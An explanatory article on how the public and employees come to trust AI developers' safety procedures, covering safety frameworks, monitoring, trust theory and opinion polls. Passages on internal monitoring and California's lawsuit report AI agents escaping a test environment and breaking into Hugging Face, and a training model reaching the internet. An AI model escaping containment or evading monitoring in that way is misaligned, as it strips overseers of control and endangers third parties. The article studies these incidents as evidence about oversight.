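# Public and Employee Trust in AI Developers' Safety Procedures

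## What it means to trust a safety procedure

A safety procedure is a formal rule or routine that an AI developer uses to test, monitor, limit or report the risks of its models. Companies that build the most capable models, including Anthropic and OpenAI, publish procedures for testing them, monitoring their behavior and deciding when to release them. Outsiders mostly cannot check whether a company follows its procedures, and its own staff can check only some of them. Customers, legislators and engineers outside the testing team therefore have to decide how far to rely on what the company reports. Social scientists study that decision as a question of trust.

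### The procedures themselves

The central document is usually a safety framework, which sets out the risks a developer tests for, the results that trigger safeguards, and who decides. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, lists dangerous capabilities and the protections planned for them. For example, for models that could significantly help people with an undergraduate science degree make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic plans to maintain automatic filters on dangerous requests, controls on who may bypass the filters, and rewards for people who find ways around them. The framework is voluntary, and the company describes the targets in its accompanying safety roadmap as public goals, "not hard commitments".

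Developers test models before release to find out whether they have crossed one of these thresholds. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under the company's own framework. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, with no person guiding each step. The framework therefore required OpenAI to strengthen its safeguards.

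A system card is the report a developer publishes on a model's test results and known limitations. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) repeats a warning from the system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The company was finding it harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and the judgement had become more subjective than it would like.

Internal monitoring covers models while they are in training or in use by staff. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* (2026) describes how OpenAI uses probes to look for patterns in a model's internal activity, and other models to read its reasoning and tool use. Investigating agents can also review the whole transcript and decide whether a human needs to step in.

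A reporting channel is a way for staff to raise a safety concern, either inside or outside the company. In March 2026 Anthropic published a revised policy on reporting breaches of its framework and protecting people who report them. The policy lets employees ask informally whether something might be a breach.

### Trust and trustworthiness

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, in the expectation that this party will do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor or control that party. Under this definition, which writers on AI still use, a person's approval of a safety test does not count as trust if they have nothing to lose from a botched test.

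Being able to predict how a safety procedure will work is not the same as trusting it. Mayer and colleagues describe a boss who always "shoots the messenger". Everyone knows how the boss will react, so nobody brings bad news. Similarly, an employee may avoid a reporting channel because they are quite certain how management would respond to a complaint.

Trustworthiness is the set of qualities that justify reliance. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) defines trust as an attitude of the person who trusts and trustworthiness as a property of the thing trusted, and says that either can exist without the other. Suppose a company has a rule that no model is released until testers have finished a set of weapons-related tests. People may or may not trust the rule, and it may or may not be trustworthy, so four situations are possible.

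| | The rule deserves trust | The rule does not deserve trust |
|---|---|---|
| **People trust it** | Testers run good tests every time, and people rely on the results. | Testers skip the tests, or the tests miss the danger. People rely on them anyway and bear the risk. |
| **People distrust it** | Testers run good tests every time, but people ignore the results or avoid a model that is safe to use. | The tests are missing or poor, and people protect themselves by not relying on them. |

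Most criticism of company safety policies is about misplaced trust. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026) warns that an organisation can claim ethical legitimacy by adopting principles while barely changing its practices, which critics call "ethics washing". *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a long study of AI systems that act on a user's behalf, cites examples from older industries, where tobacco companies misled customers about smoking and Volkswagen betrayed its buyers over emissions. Misplaced distrust is also harmful, because people then give up protection or a product that would have served them well.

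Jacovi, Miller and colleagues add that trust is warranted only if it results from the trustworthiness of the thing being trusted. Their test is to imagine making the thing worse and ask whether the trust would fall. If a user trusts a model because its interface looks polished, worse predictions behind the same interface would not reduce that trust, so it is unwarranted even if the model is excellent. They wrote about AI models, but the idea also applies to procedures. A reader who trusts a safety framework because it is long and well presented would trust it just as much if nobody ever ran the tests it describes.

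The same paper describes an experiment to test this, in which researchers measure trust, change the real quality of the model, and measure trust again. This is possible with a model in a laboratory, but nobody can secretly suspend a developer's release rules to see whether public trust changes. It is therefore much harder to show that trust in a real company's procedures is warranted than to show that people trust them.

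### Ability, integrity and benevolence

According to Mayer and colleagues, people judge whether someone deserves trust by three qualities. Ability is skill within a particular domain, so a company may be excellent at building models and mediocre at testing them for danger. Integrity means keeping to principles that the person judging finds acceptable, and it includes doing what one says one will do. Benevolence is wanting to do good to that person, apart from any profit motive. The three can vary independently, and a serious lack of any one can be enough to undermine trust.

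The model describes how one individual comes to trust another within an organisation, so applying it to a whole company is a stretch, though a common one. In the model, people have little evidence of benevolence early in a relationship, so they rely on integrity, which they can judge from third parties and a visible record. Benevolence matters more later, once they have dealt with each other directly. Most members of the public never deal directly with an AI developer's decision-makers, so on this account they stay at the early stage, when a broken promise affects trust most.

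The dispute over Anthropic's framework is almost entirely about integrity. Earlier versions committed the company to reducing the risk from its models to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer pauses alone, careless ones may set the pace. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), objected that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Someone can accept Anthropic's reasoning, think well of its skills and intentions, and still agree with that objection.

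### Trust through institutions and trust through people

Interaction-based trust comes from direct and repeated dealings with a party or its people. Institution-based trust rests on impersonal structures around the party. *Trust and Institutions* (Bachmann and Inkpen, 2007) includes laws, professional codes, employment contracts and corporate reputations among these structures.

An employee can have either kind of trust. An engineer who has never met the testing team may rely on the company to run its tests because the engineer expects the company not to risk breaking SB 53, California's law on the risks of advanced AI. A colleague may rely on the company because a manager has twice taken the colleague's concerns seriously and had a test rerun.

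Outsiders' trust can also be institution-based or interaction-based. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI agreed to give four independent organisations deep access to its models and internal systems. A hospital that relies on OpenAI because of those organisations' assessments has institution-based trust. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an online forum discussion, one participant recalled that in almost every conversation on the subject, Anthropic employees had called the framework an explicit commitment to which outsiders should hold the company. This is one person's memory, but it illustrates interaction-based trust, because the outsider took assurance from individual staff rather than from any law or audit.

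According to Bachmann and Inkpen, institution-based trust means trusting a company because of the institutions around it, which is different from trusting the institutions themselves. Someone with a low opinion of California's regulators may still think that the threat of a lawsuit keeps OpenAI careful, while someone who admires the outside assessors may think no better of OpenAI for letting them in.

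Whether this kind of reliance counts as trust depends on how much protection institutions provide. Mayer and colleagues hold that people can cooperate without trust where outside controls would punish any deceit, because the controls leave them with little vulnerability. No existing law or audit comes close to removing the risk that a developer's safety tests miss something, so this reliance still counts as trust.

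### The system, the company and the procedures

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* distinguishes trust in an AI system from trust in its developer. In one example, a user believes that an assistant books holidays to suit the user's tastes, but its developer has built it to favour airlines and hotels that pay for this treatment. The assistant does its job competently, so the user's mistake was to trust the developer's motives.

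People can trust a developer's safety procedures separately from its technology or the company itself. In *Who to Trust, How and Why*, Duenser and Douglas (2023) use the term "procedural trust" for trust that relies on formal systems to limit the risk of trusting others, which helps explain why people can use a technology while distrusting its maker. Someone might ask a chatbot for medical information every day, regard the company behind it as greedy, and still think its release tests are sound because outsiders check them. An answer to a survey question about "trust in AI" could refer to any of these. Terms in the research literature can be ambiguous too. Duenser and Douglas reviewed 172 papers and found that they often used "trust" and "trustworthiness" interchangeably.

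A better procedure can increase trust in the people behind it. *The Effect of the Performance Appraisal System on Trust for Management* (Mayer and Davis, 1999) followed employees for 14 months as their organisation introduced an appraisal system they found more acceptable. Trust in top management rose, and employees' views of management's ability, benevolence and integrity accounted for the link between the new system and that rise. The effect may well be weaker for AI safety procedures, because appraisal affects every employee personally, while few employees of an AI company will ever see a weapons test.

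### Whether staff follow a procedure, and whether it works

A safety procedure can fail because the company doesn't follow it or because its tests are inadequate. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed the first year of its safety framework and admitted to lapses of both kinds. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late, a minor failure to follow the rule. Some evaluations had also lacked basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do, such as giving it many attempts and keeping the best. That is more troubling, because a company could run such tests on time for years and still underestimate its models' abilities. Anthropic itself judged that all the lapses posed minimal risk.

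Evidence that a procedure works is harder to get than evidence that staff follow it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the company later replayed the recorded activity through its improved monitoring. Business Today reports that the new system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment, more than 30 hours before they had breached Hugging Face. But the designers already knew what the attack looked like, so the replay is weaker evidence than a live case from September. In that case, a model in training reached the internet through a configuration error, the monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Neither case shows how often the monitoring misses something.

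OpenAI eventually wants to write "safety cases", which are structured, evidence-based arguments about a model's risks, as other safety-critical industries do. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called them an aspiration and acknowledged how hard it would be to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

The qualities that Mayer and colleagues identified match these questions fairly well. Whether staff follow a procedure depends mostly on the company's integrity, and whether the procedure works depends on the company's ability. Benevolence matters where the written rules leave the company free to choose.

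### What each observer can see

A safety researcher inside the company has the closest view of its procedures, because they run tests, read raw results and may see what the monitoring flags. Even this view is limited, since Anthropic's security plans in 2024 included role-based permissions and compartmentalized sensitive information to reduce theft and insider risk. Someone who tests for biological hazards may know little about how colleagues monitor a training run. Full access would not settle whether a test works either, as Anthropic's remark about subjective judgements shows.

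Other employees, such as those in sales or product design, see internal announcements and policies, sometimes before the public does. For example, Anthropic's staff received the revised reporting policy in February 2026, and the public received it in March. These employees can notice a postponed launch, use the reporting channel and ask friends on the safety team, but they would not normally read test logs.

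A regulator sees what the law requires a company to hand over and what an investigation finds. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro. Such a list provides good evidence of where procedures failed, but little evidence of how often they worked. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed going further, with mandatory outside testing, regulators who can block a release, and evaluators with employee-like access to companies.

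The public can read published frameworks, system cards, news coverage and some longer reports with passages removed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes an appendix on how the company monitors its own use of its models and the limitations of that monitoring. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), an analysis from the AI governance research group GovAI, independent review of such a report is compulsory only if the model is "highly capable", which is a very high bar, and Anthropic considers the report significantly redacted. Outside assessors can tell the public more, within limits. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo Research, one of the four outside organisations at OpenAI, may publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may,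 however, disclose a refusal.

The public can see what a company has promised and part of what it admits, but has to take the company's word for most of the rest. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026), which argues for independent certification, concludes that developers "cannot earn trust through self-attestation". This is persuasive as a claim about warranted trust, because readers have little means of telling an honest self-assessment from a flattering one. Whether people actually withhold trust from companies that vouch for themselves is an empirical question.

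## Theories of how formal rules create trust

Sociologists have long studied why people rely on strangers and on organisations they cannot check. Their theories grew out of work on subjects such as money, doctor-patient relationships and the unspoken rules of everyday life. Later writers applied them to dealings between companies. These theories help explain how a rule can lead people to trust a company even if they have never seen anyone apply it. Some also give reasons to doubt that such trust is justified.

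### How rules stand in for personal acquaintance

*Understanding Trust from the Perspective of Sociological Neoinstitutionalism* (Möllering, 2005) describes three sources of trust that the sociologist Lynne Zucker identified in a 1986 study of the American economy between 1840 and 1920. Process-based trust comes from past dealings, whether experienced directly or heard about from others. Characteristic-based trust comes from social similarity, such as a shared family background or ethnicity. Institutional-based trust comes from formal structures, including professional bodies, banks and legal regulation. An engineer at an AI company might rely on the testing team because they have worked together for years, because they trained in the same university laboratory, or because a second team has to approve the results. According to *Trust* (Frederiksen, 2017), only formal structures extend trust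 efficiently to strangers.

Bachmann and Inkpen explain how these structures affect dealings between companies. They define trust as a decision to rely on someone at some risk, whereas Mayer and colleagues define it as a willingness to do so. Under Bachmann and Inkpen's stricter definition, a hospital that installs a developer's model has trusted the developer, but a survey respondent who calls the developer reliable has not.

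The argument begins with two people who want to do business but don't know each other. A third person whom they both trust can vouch for each of them, but such people are scarce, and finding one takes effort and money. Laws, professional codes and reputations can provide the same assurance impersonally to everyone in an economy at once, and no single user has to pay for them directly. A hospital can trust OpenAI without knowing anyone there if it believes the law would make carelessness expensive for the company.

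Rules reduce risk mainly by giving both sides the same expectations. Two companies that sign a contract know roughly what the law requires, so each can predict what the other will do without discussing what would happen in a dispute. Bachmann and Inkpen also quote the management scholar Harrison McKnight and colleagues, who in 1998 defined institution-based trust as the security people feel because of "guarantees, safety nets, or other structures".

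Expectations about AI safety are much less settled than those about contracts. A customer and a developer may agree that the developer will test a model for biological risks, yet imagine quite different tests. For example, some of Anthropic's early evaluations lacked basic techniques that an outsider who had read its framework could easily have assumed they used.

Bachmann and Inkpen argue that the law works best when its punishments are possible but not used. It is enough for two companies that work together to know vaguely that a court could act. Once one of them sues, the process is slow and expensive, and they may never work together again. But the law does little for trust if both sides know that nobody can enforce a contract. Bachmann and Inkpen take this idea from the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who thought of political power in a similar way. In Luhmann's *Trust and Power*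 (2017), the editors explain that physical force becomes a future event that people can avoid by keeping to the rules.

Contract law can work without being invoked because courts have enforced it for centuries. Laws on advanced AI have no such history, so neither companies nor the public can easily predict what would follow a breach. California's lawsuit against OpenAI is a failure of the law in Bachmann and Inkpen's sense, since the threat of punishment did not prevent the dispute. The lawsuit could still make that threat more believable to other developers.

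Reputation works in much the same way as law. A company that values its reputation will avoid conduct that could damage it, which makes its behavior more predictable. Bachmann and Inkpen add that a powerful customer's reputation can deter its suppliers from cheating, because other companies may also avoid a supplier known to have cheated ExxonMobil. For AI developers, this effect depends on someone discovering the misconduct, and a skipped safety test may leave no evidence outside the company.

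Relying on a company because of the institutions around it is different from trusting those institutions, but Möllering argues that people cannot do one without the other. If a hospital relies on a developer because outside assessors examine it, the hospital must also trust the assessors. The sociologist Susan Shapiro worried in 1987 that this leads to an endless spiral, in which each guardian needs another guardian. Luhmann thought people could avoid the spiral by trusting that a system's built-in controls work, without understanding the whole system. Möllering thinks trust begins when people accept the assurance they have and stop asking for more. This seems to describe trust accurately, but it gives no guidance on when it is wise to stop asking.

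### When institutions matter most

According to Bachmann and Inkpen, institutions are especially useful when a relationship is new, when the institutions are strong, when people must decide quickly, and when a transaction is unusual. In a 2011 journal article that developed the paper, they argued that different situations call for different mechanisms.

Their example of a new relationship is a joint venture, in which a manager knows little about the people the other company has sent. Clear operating rules and the option of legal action may persuade the manager to take a chance on them, and these safeguards matter less as the managers get to know each other. Similarly, written safety procedures could affect the trust of an engineer who has just joined an AI company more than that of a colleague who has watched managers handle ten launches. Members of the public never gain that experience,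 so rules should keep mattering to them.

Institutions also differ in strength. Bachmann and Inkpen contrast Germany, where companies can start by relying on detailed legal codes and active industry associations, with countries such as China and India, where personal trust may be the only option. They say that the United States and Britain regulate business less heavily than Germany, and that high-tech industries there benefit from trust between individuals. These are broad generalisations from 2007, but they describe American AI developers fairly well. Anthropic and OpenAI work largely under frameworks they wrote themselves, and the laws that apply to them are new. Investors can make up for weak rules by getting to know the people who run these companies, but patients whose hospitals use the companies' models cannot.

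Quick decisions leave no time to build a relationship. Companies that trade simple goods once can rely on a minimal expectation that the other side will honour the contract, and someone who signs up for a chatbot in two minutes does something similar. This minimal trust extends only to what the contract covers. It may be enough for a monthly subscription, but it gives the user no reason to think that the developer adequately tests whether its models could help someone build weapons.

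Bachmann and Inkpen use the building of the Holocaust memorial in Berlin as an example of an unusual transaction. The architects, politicians, campaign groups and construction firms had no routine for working together and could hardly have built enough trust through personal contact alone. They relied partly on one another's reputations and partly on decision procedures with political legitimacy. The release of an AI model with new and dangerous abilities is also hard to compare with earlier cases. However, OpenAI assessed its Astra model against thresholds it had set itself, so the procedure lacked the political legitimacy that helped in Berlin.

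The theory therefore suggests that people who deal with AI developers greatly need institutions, because their relationship is often new, their decisions are quick and the technology is unfamiliar. It also suggests that the available institutions are too weak to meet much of that need.

### Why the public may trust a system and not a product

Bachmann and Inkpen wrote about companies that choose their partners, but people affected by AI often have no such choice. Luhmann (2000), in *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust*, uses "trust" only where someone could have acted differently, as when a parent takes the risk of hiring a babysitter and may regret it. Luhmann uses "confidence" where people do not consider an alternative, as when they leave home every morning without a weapon. If something goes wrong, they blame the world rather than their own decision.

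An employee can leave an AI company and a business can change supplier, so both can trust a developer in Luhmann's sense. Someone applying to an employer that uses AI to sort job applications may only be able to have confidence or lack it. Luhmann says that people who lack trust hold back from saving or investing, while people who lack confidence feel alienated. If he is right, AI could sell well while much of the public is deeply uneasy about it.

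Knowles and Richards (2021), in *The Sanction of Authority*, also argue that the public's distrust will not show up in the market, because most people are subject to AI without choosing to adopt it. They think this makes Mayer and colleagues' model a poor guide to public trust. To judge an AI system's ability, benevolence and integrity, a person would need expertise, time and a way of noticing the system. Even an expert could not do this for every system that affects their life. Deciding whether AI is good for society is also a different kind of judgement from deciding whether to rely on a colleague for one task.

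Knowles and Richards propose that the public relates to AI as an institution, meaning the rules for organisations that build or use AI and the means of enforcing them. People trust this institution if they think it leads organisations to build reasonably safe systems and use them responsibly. On this view, a harmful product from one AI company can reduce trust in all of them, because people see it as a failure of regulation.

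In one theory, which draws on the sociologist Anthony Giddens, a system of formal rules needs three things to create trust. The first is a shared language, so that "fair" or "safe" means roughly the same to a developer and an inspector. The second is a set of norms, which lose their force if people can break them without punishment. The third is officials who have enough power to act and are themselves subject to checks. A published safety framework supplies some of the language and states some norms, but it cannot give an outsider the power to enforce them.

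Knowles and Richards doubt that ordinary people could use technical documentation, such as system cards, to decide which AI systems to trust. They want developers to write it for expert auditors, who would rule on individual systems and build up a body of precedents, like case law. The public would need to know only that someone competent had examined the system and had the authority to act. Knowles and Richards also suggest that explaining to the public how a model works could reduce trust, because doing so implies that people have to judge the model for themselves.

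Knowles and Richards recommend that companies and regulators publicly acknowledge when they find and withdraw a harmful system. This seems to conflict with Bachmann and Inkpen's view that punishment works best unseen, but Bachmann and Inkpen are writing about business partners, whose relationship a lawsuit can ruin, while Knowles and Richards are writing about the public, who can learn from a lawsuit that a rule has force. The lawsuit might also alarm people by revealing a danger they had not known about. Knowles and Richards's argument is theoretical, and they offer no data on which reaction is stronger.

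### Formal procedures as ceremony

Research on organisations whose rules have little to do with their work poses the strongest challenge to these theories. *Institutionalized Organizations*, a 1977 article by the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan, argues that organisations often adopt formal structures because society expects them to. The structures bring legitimacy and resources and help the organisation survive, whether or not they improve its work.

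Meyer and Rowan give safety rules as one example. An organisation needs no-smoking signs, even unenforced ones, to avoid accusations of negligence. Companies also commission economic analyses that nobody may read or believe, because these reassure investors and provide an excuse if a plan fails. When the official structure gets in the way of daily work, organisations quietly separate the two. They then rely on what Meyer and Rowan call "a logic of confidence and good faith" instead of inspection.

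Without anyone lying, an AI company could appoint a safety committee, publish a long framework and hold regular reviews while its launch dates still depended on competitors. Meyer and Rowan expected ceremony to matter most where outsiders find results hard to judge, as in schools and research departments. Safety testing seems to fit that description, because a year without a catastrophe could be due to excellent tests, poor tests combined with good luck, or a model that was never dangerous.

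This theory also predicts that formal rules will raise trust. Meyer and Rowan say that employees and government agencies are inclined to trust an organisation's hiring if it follows accepted procedures. A survey finding that people place more trust in companies with safety frameworks would therefore fit both the view that rules control behaviour and the view that they are only for show. Researchers need evidence of what the company does to tell which view is right.

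Audits do not automatically provide that evidence. Michael Power's *The Audit Society* describes how auditing grew rapidly in Britain and North America from the early 1980s, spreading from company accounts to medicine, teaching and the environment. Power calls audits "rituals of verification", and one of his main concerns is that auditors often check an organisation's control systems instead of its actual work. An auditor might confirm that an AI company has a procedure for approving tests, with signatures and dates, without checking whether the tests could detect a dangerous model.

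Supporters of formal rules can reply that visible enforcement shows which rules work and which are only ceremonial. Knowles and Richards list self-certification by many separate organisations, and quiet handling of untrustworthy systems, among the things that damage public trust. A company that only wants to look careful can easily write a policy, but it will be reluctant to accept an inspector who can delay a profitable launch. Publicly stopping a launch is therefore better evidence that the rules work than having a rule that allows launches to be stopped.

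This reply works only if enforcement covers what matters for safety. A regulator could regularly fine companies for late paperwork and still miss weak tests. An absence of penalties is also hard to interpret, because it might mean that every company complies or that nobody is checking.

### What a published framework tells an outsider

Publishing a safety framework may be only weak evidence that a company is careful. Consider a hypothetical group of 200 AI companies, of which 100 are careful and 100 are careless. Suppose 95 of the careful companies and 80 of the careless ones publish a framework. Of the 175 companies that publish, 95 are careful, or 54%. Learning that a company has published a framework should therefore raise an outsider's belief that it is careful only from 50% to 54%.

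An inspection is more informative if careless companies usually fail it. If 90 careful companies and 30 careless ones pass, then 90 of the 120 that pass are careful, and the outsider's confidence that a passing company is careful rises to 75%. The table shows two more cases.

| What the outsider learns (invented numbers) | Careful companies, out of 100 | Careless companies, out of 100 | Belief that the company is careful |
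|---|---|---|---|
| It publishes a framework | 95 | 80 | 54% |
| It does not publish one | 5 | 20 | 20% |
| It passes a strict inspection | 90 | 30 | 75% |
| It passes a lenient inspection | 90 | 85 | 51% |

Under these assumptions, failing to publish a framework is much stronger evidence than publishing one. Having a framework may not be enough to earn trust, although outsiders would notice its absence. The lenient inspection illustrates Power's worry, since an outsider learns even less from an audit that almost everyone passes than from publication.

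Publishing a safety framework helps distinguish careful companies from careless ones only if careful companies are more likely to publish, regardless of how many companies do so overall. If a law required every company to publish a framework, publication would no longer distinguish between them. The law could still be valuable, because regulators and journalists could check each company against what it had promised.

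Nobody knows the real percentages, because no agreed list of careful AI companies exists. The calculation also describes how much a reader's belief should change, whereas a real reader might be greatly impressed by a long document or ignore a strict inspection.

### Mediation and moderation

Researchers often study how rules affect trust using a mediation model, in which one thing affects another through a third. For example, clear rules about releasing AI models might make employees see the company's decisions as fairer and therefore trust the company more. Weibel and colleagues tested mediation in a study of employees' trust.

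The simplest version uses two equations, leaving out constants and random error:

perceived fairness = *a* × rules

trust = *c′* × rules + *b* × perceived fairness

Here *a* is the effect of rules on perceived fairness, and *b* is the effect of perceived fairness on trust when the rules stay the same. The indirect effect of rules, which runs through fairness, is *a* × *b*. The direct effect, *c′*, covers every other route from rules to trust. The total effect is *c′* + *a* × *b*.

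Suppose *a* is 0.5, *b* is 0.4 and *c′* is 0.1. If a company's score for the clarity of its rules rises by one point, perceived fairness rises by 0.5 points, which raises trust by 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 points. The direct effect adds 0.1, so trust rises by 0.3 points in total, and perceived fairness mediates two thirds of the effect.

Such a result would suggest that employees care about how the company makes decisions, not only about having rules to point to. However, a survey taken at one time cannot establish this, because employees who already like their company may both describe its decisions as fair and say they trust it, even if neither opinion causes the other. An experiment that randomly gave some employees clearer rules would properly measure the total effect of those rules on trust, but liking the company could still distort the estimate of *b*. And because the model measures perceived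 fairness, its results would be the same if the procedures were only for show but employees believed they were fair.

Known risk could change the strength of these effects, which would make it a moderator. Known risk means a hazard of the company's work that its staff or the public are aware of. To include it, researchers can let the effect of rules on perceived fairness vary:

indirect effect = (*a* + *d* × known risk) × *b*

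Suppose known risk is 0 in a company whose staff see little danger in its work and 1 in a company whose staff see a great deal. Then *d* measures how much the danger changes the effect of rules on perceived fairness. With the same invented numbers as before, the indirect effect is 0.2 where known risk is 0.

The theories support either a positive or a negative *d*. Staff who know that a model could help someone build a weapon may value strict release rules more because they need more protection. If *d* is 0.3, the indirect effect where known risk is 1 rises to 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. But staff who understand the danger may also notice how little the rules do about it and dismiss them as ceremony. If *d* is −0.3, the indirect effect falls to 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08.

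Known risk moderates the effect of a safety rule when it changes how strongly employees respond to the rule, which is different from lowering their trust in general. Employees of a company that does dangerous work might trust it less on average but respond more strongly to a new safety rule. To detect moderation, researchers would have to compare the effect of rules at high and low levels of known risk, not just average trust at each level.

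## Surveys of the public

Most Americans and Britons tell pollsters that they distrust or dislike AI companies, though the size of that majority depends heavily on the question. Pollsters usually ask about the companies, their leaders or their products, and rarely about the tests and rules that are supposed to keep models safe, so even an accurate poll may reveal little about trust in safety procedures.

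### Recent results

Leaders of AI companies get some of the worst ratings. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, 45% of American adults had no trust at all in them and 29% answered "not so much". Only 3% had a lot of trust, and 21% had some.

The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* gives the results of a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on September 20. Of the 1,277 American adults who answered online, 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society.

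*Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that in November 2026, 33% of American adults had confidence in tech leaders to act in the public's best interests, a lower share than for any other group in the survey. This question covered the whole technology industry. In February, Pew had asked 5,119 adults about AI in particular, and about six in ten were not confident in American companies to develop and use it responsibly (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026).

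The largest of these surveys comes from Anthropic (2026), an AI developer, which published the first results of its "Public Record" in June. The polling company YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. Only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution listed. Anthropic has an interest in the subject and links the findings to its own policy proposals. But YouGov did the fieldwork, and Anthropic is unlikely to have chosen such an unfavorable result to make itself look good.

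*New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reports that three in five people in Britain are not fans of the big AI companies. YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* adds that tobacco and gambling companies are far more unpopular. People can dislike a company without distrusting it, as when they dislike their bank but keep their savings there.

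Trust is much higher in many other countries. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) uses surveys by the research company Morning Consult to compare "net trust" in ChatGPT across 28 countries, meaning the percentage of people who trust the brand minus the percentage who distrust it. ChatGPT scored 80.4 in Nigeria, 72.5 in India and 55.5 in Brazil, compared with 18.0 in the United States, 11.2 in Britain and 3.0 in Canada. Over the year to April 2026, its score rose 9.9 points in India and fell 6.5 points in Australia.

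These differences are too large to dismiss but hard to interpret. People in some countries may be more likely to answer any question about a well-known brand favourably. Consumer surveys may also miss poorer and rural people, who could feel differently. A Nigerian student who trusts ChatGPT to help with an essay may have no view on how OpenAI tests for biological weapons risks.

### The effect of wording

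Sampling error explains little of the variation among the American polls. The margin of error was 3 percentage points in the Reuters/Ipsos poll and 0.6 in Anthropic's, but the share of Americans giving a trusting answer ranges from 12% to 33%, depending on what the pollster asked. The table shows how much that share depends on whether people can avoid taking a side.

| What American adults rated | Trusting answer | Distrusting answer | Neither |
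|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders of AI companies (Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026) | 24% | 74% | about 2% |
| Whether company leaders are trustworthy, as two separate statements (Laughlin, May 2026) | 12% | 28% | at least 60% |
| OpenAI, "to do the right thing" (Laughlin, March and April 2026) | 32% | 23% | 44% |
| Anthropic, "to do the right thing" (Laughlin, March and April 2026) | 17% | 9% | 73% |

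In the Quinnipiac poll, almost everyone picked a level of trust. In the Morning Consult survey, people could agree or not with each statement in a long list about AI companies. 12% agreed that the leaders are generally credible and trustworthy, and 28% agreed that untrustworthy people run the companies, so at least 60% agreed with neither. Someone who has never thought about AI executives could reasonably tell Quinnipiac that they have "not so much" trust in them. Quinnipiac's 74% therefore probably includes both people who think the executives are dishonest and people who have no reason to rely on them.

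AI companies look better still in questions about individual brands. Across ten leading AI brands, average net trust in April 2026 was 8.5, so more people trusted the typical brand than distrusted it. A few days later, when Morning Consult asked 1,048 adults whether they trusted "AI companies" to use AI responsibly, the net score was −14. But most consumer brands do better than the AI brands, and AI has the tenth-highest average distrust of the 198 product categories Morning Consult tracks.

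Reported trust also depends on how a pollster treats people with no opinion. In one survey, fewer than a third of American adults trusted OpenAI to do the right thing, but the figure was 58% among those with an opinion.

People rate a product differently from the company that makes it. ChatGPT has a net trust score of 18 in the United States, compared with 9 for OpenAI. Some people who trust ChatGPT may not know that OpenAI makes it.

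A survey's subject may also affect how much trust people report. According to Information Age's *Australians may love genAI, but we don't trust it*, a privacy survey by Australia's information commissioner found that just 4% of people believed AI companies were worthy of their trust, compared with 3% for social media companies. Yet ChatGPT's net trust in Australia is low but positive. People are probably less trusting when they have just answered questions about companies misusing their data.

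Wording can even change how institutions rank. In Anthropic's survey, 20% of Americans trusted the federal government and 15% trusted AI companies. In Morning Consult's, the federal government scored −28, below the companies' −14. Anthropic asked who should make decisions about how AI is developed and used, which is partly a question about legitimate authority. Morning Consult asked who could use AI responsibly, which may bring to mind government surveillance or a botched benefits system. The surveys were also about six months apart, so wording may not account for the whole reversal.

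Reuters/Ipsos asked a different question, whether companies have gone far enough. The 73% would include both people who fully expect a developer to follow its published rules but worry that the rules are too weak, and people who think the company ignores its rules.

Other well-known figures measure attitudes toward AI in general, not trust in companies. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. Many of them may be thinking about work, since 71% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. That concern is compatible with trust in a developer's safety procedures, because a company that is honest and tests its models thoroughly for weapons risks could still build one that puts people out of work.

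### Questions about safety procedures

None of these pollsters reports a question about a named safety procedure, such as Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* or OpenAI's tests for dangerous cybersecurity abilities. The closest is YouGov's *How much confidence, if any, do you have in artificial intelligence* (2026), which asked people in Britain on September 25, 2026, about their confidence in AI companies "to be able to control their models" and to prevent the models from being used to hack confidential data.

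This question comes close to asking whether safeguards work, but it combines two problems. A company might keep its own agents inside a test environment and still fail to stop criminals from misusing a released model. A respondent who had confidence in the company on only one of these would have no good way to answer. The question also doesn't specify how the company would do either, so respondents could be thinking of filters, staff monitoring or nothing in particular.

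Pollsters have a good reason to avoid more specific questions. If 73% of Americans have no opinion of Anthropic as a brand, very few can have a considered opinion of its safety framework. Many would probably answer anyway, guessing from the name or from their feelings about AI. A pollster could describe the procedure first, but would then measure reactions to a short description, which might sound more reassuring than the full procedure.

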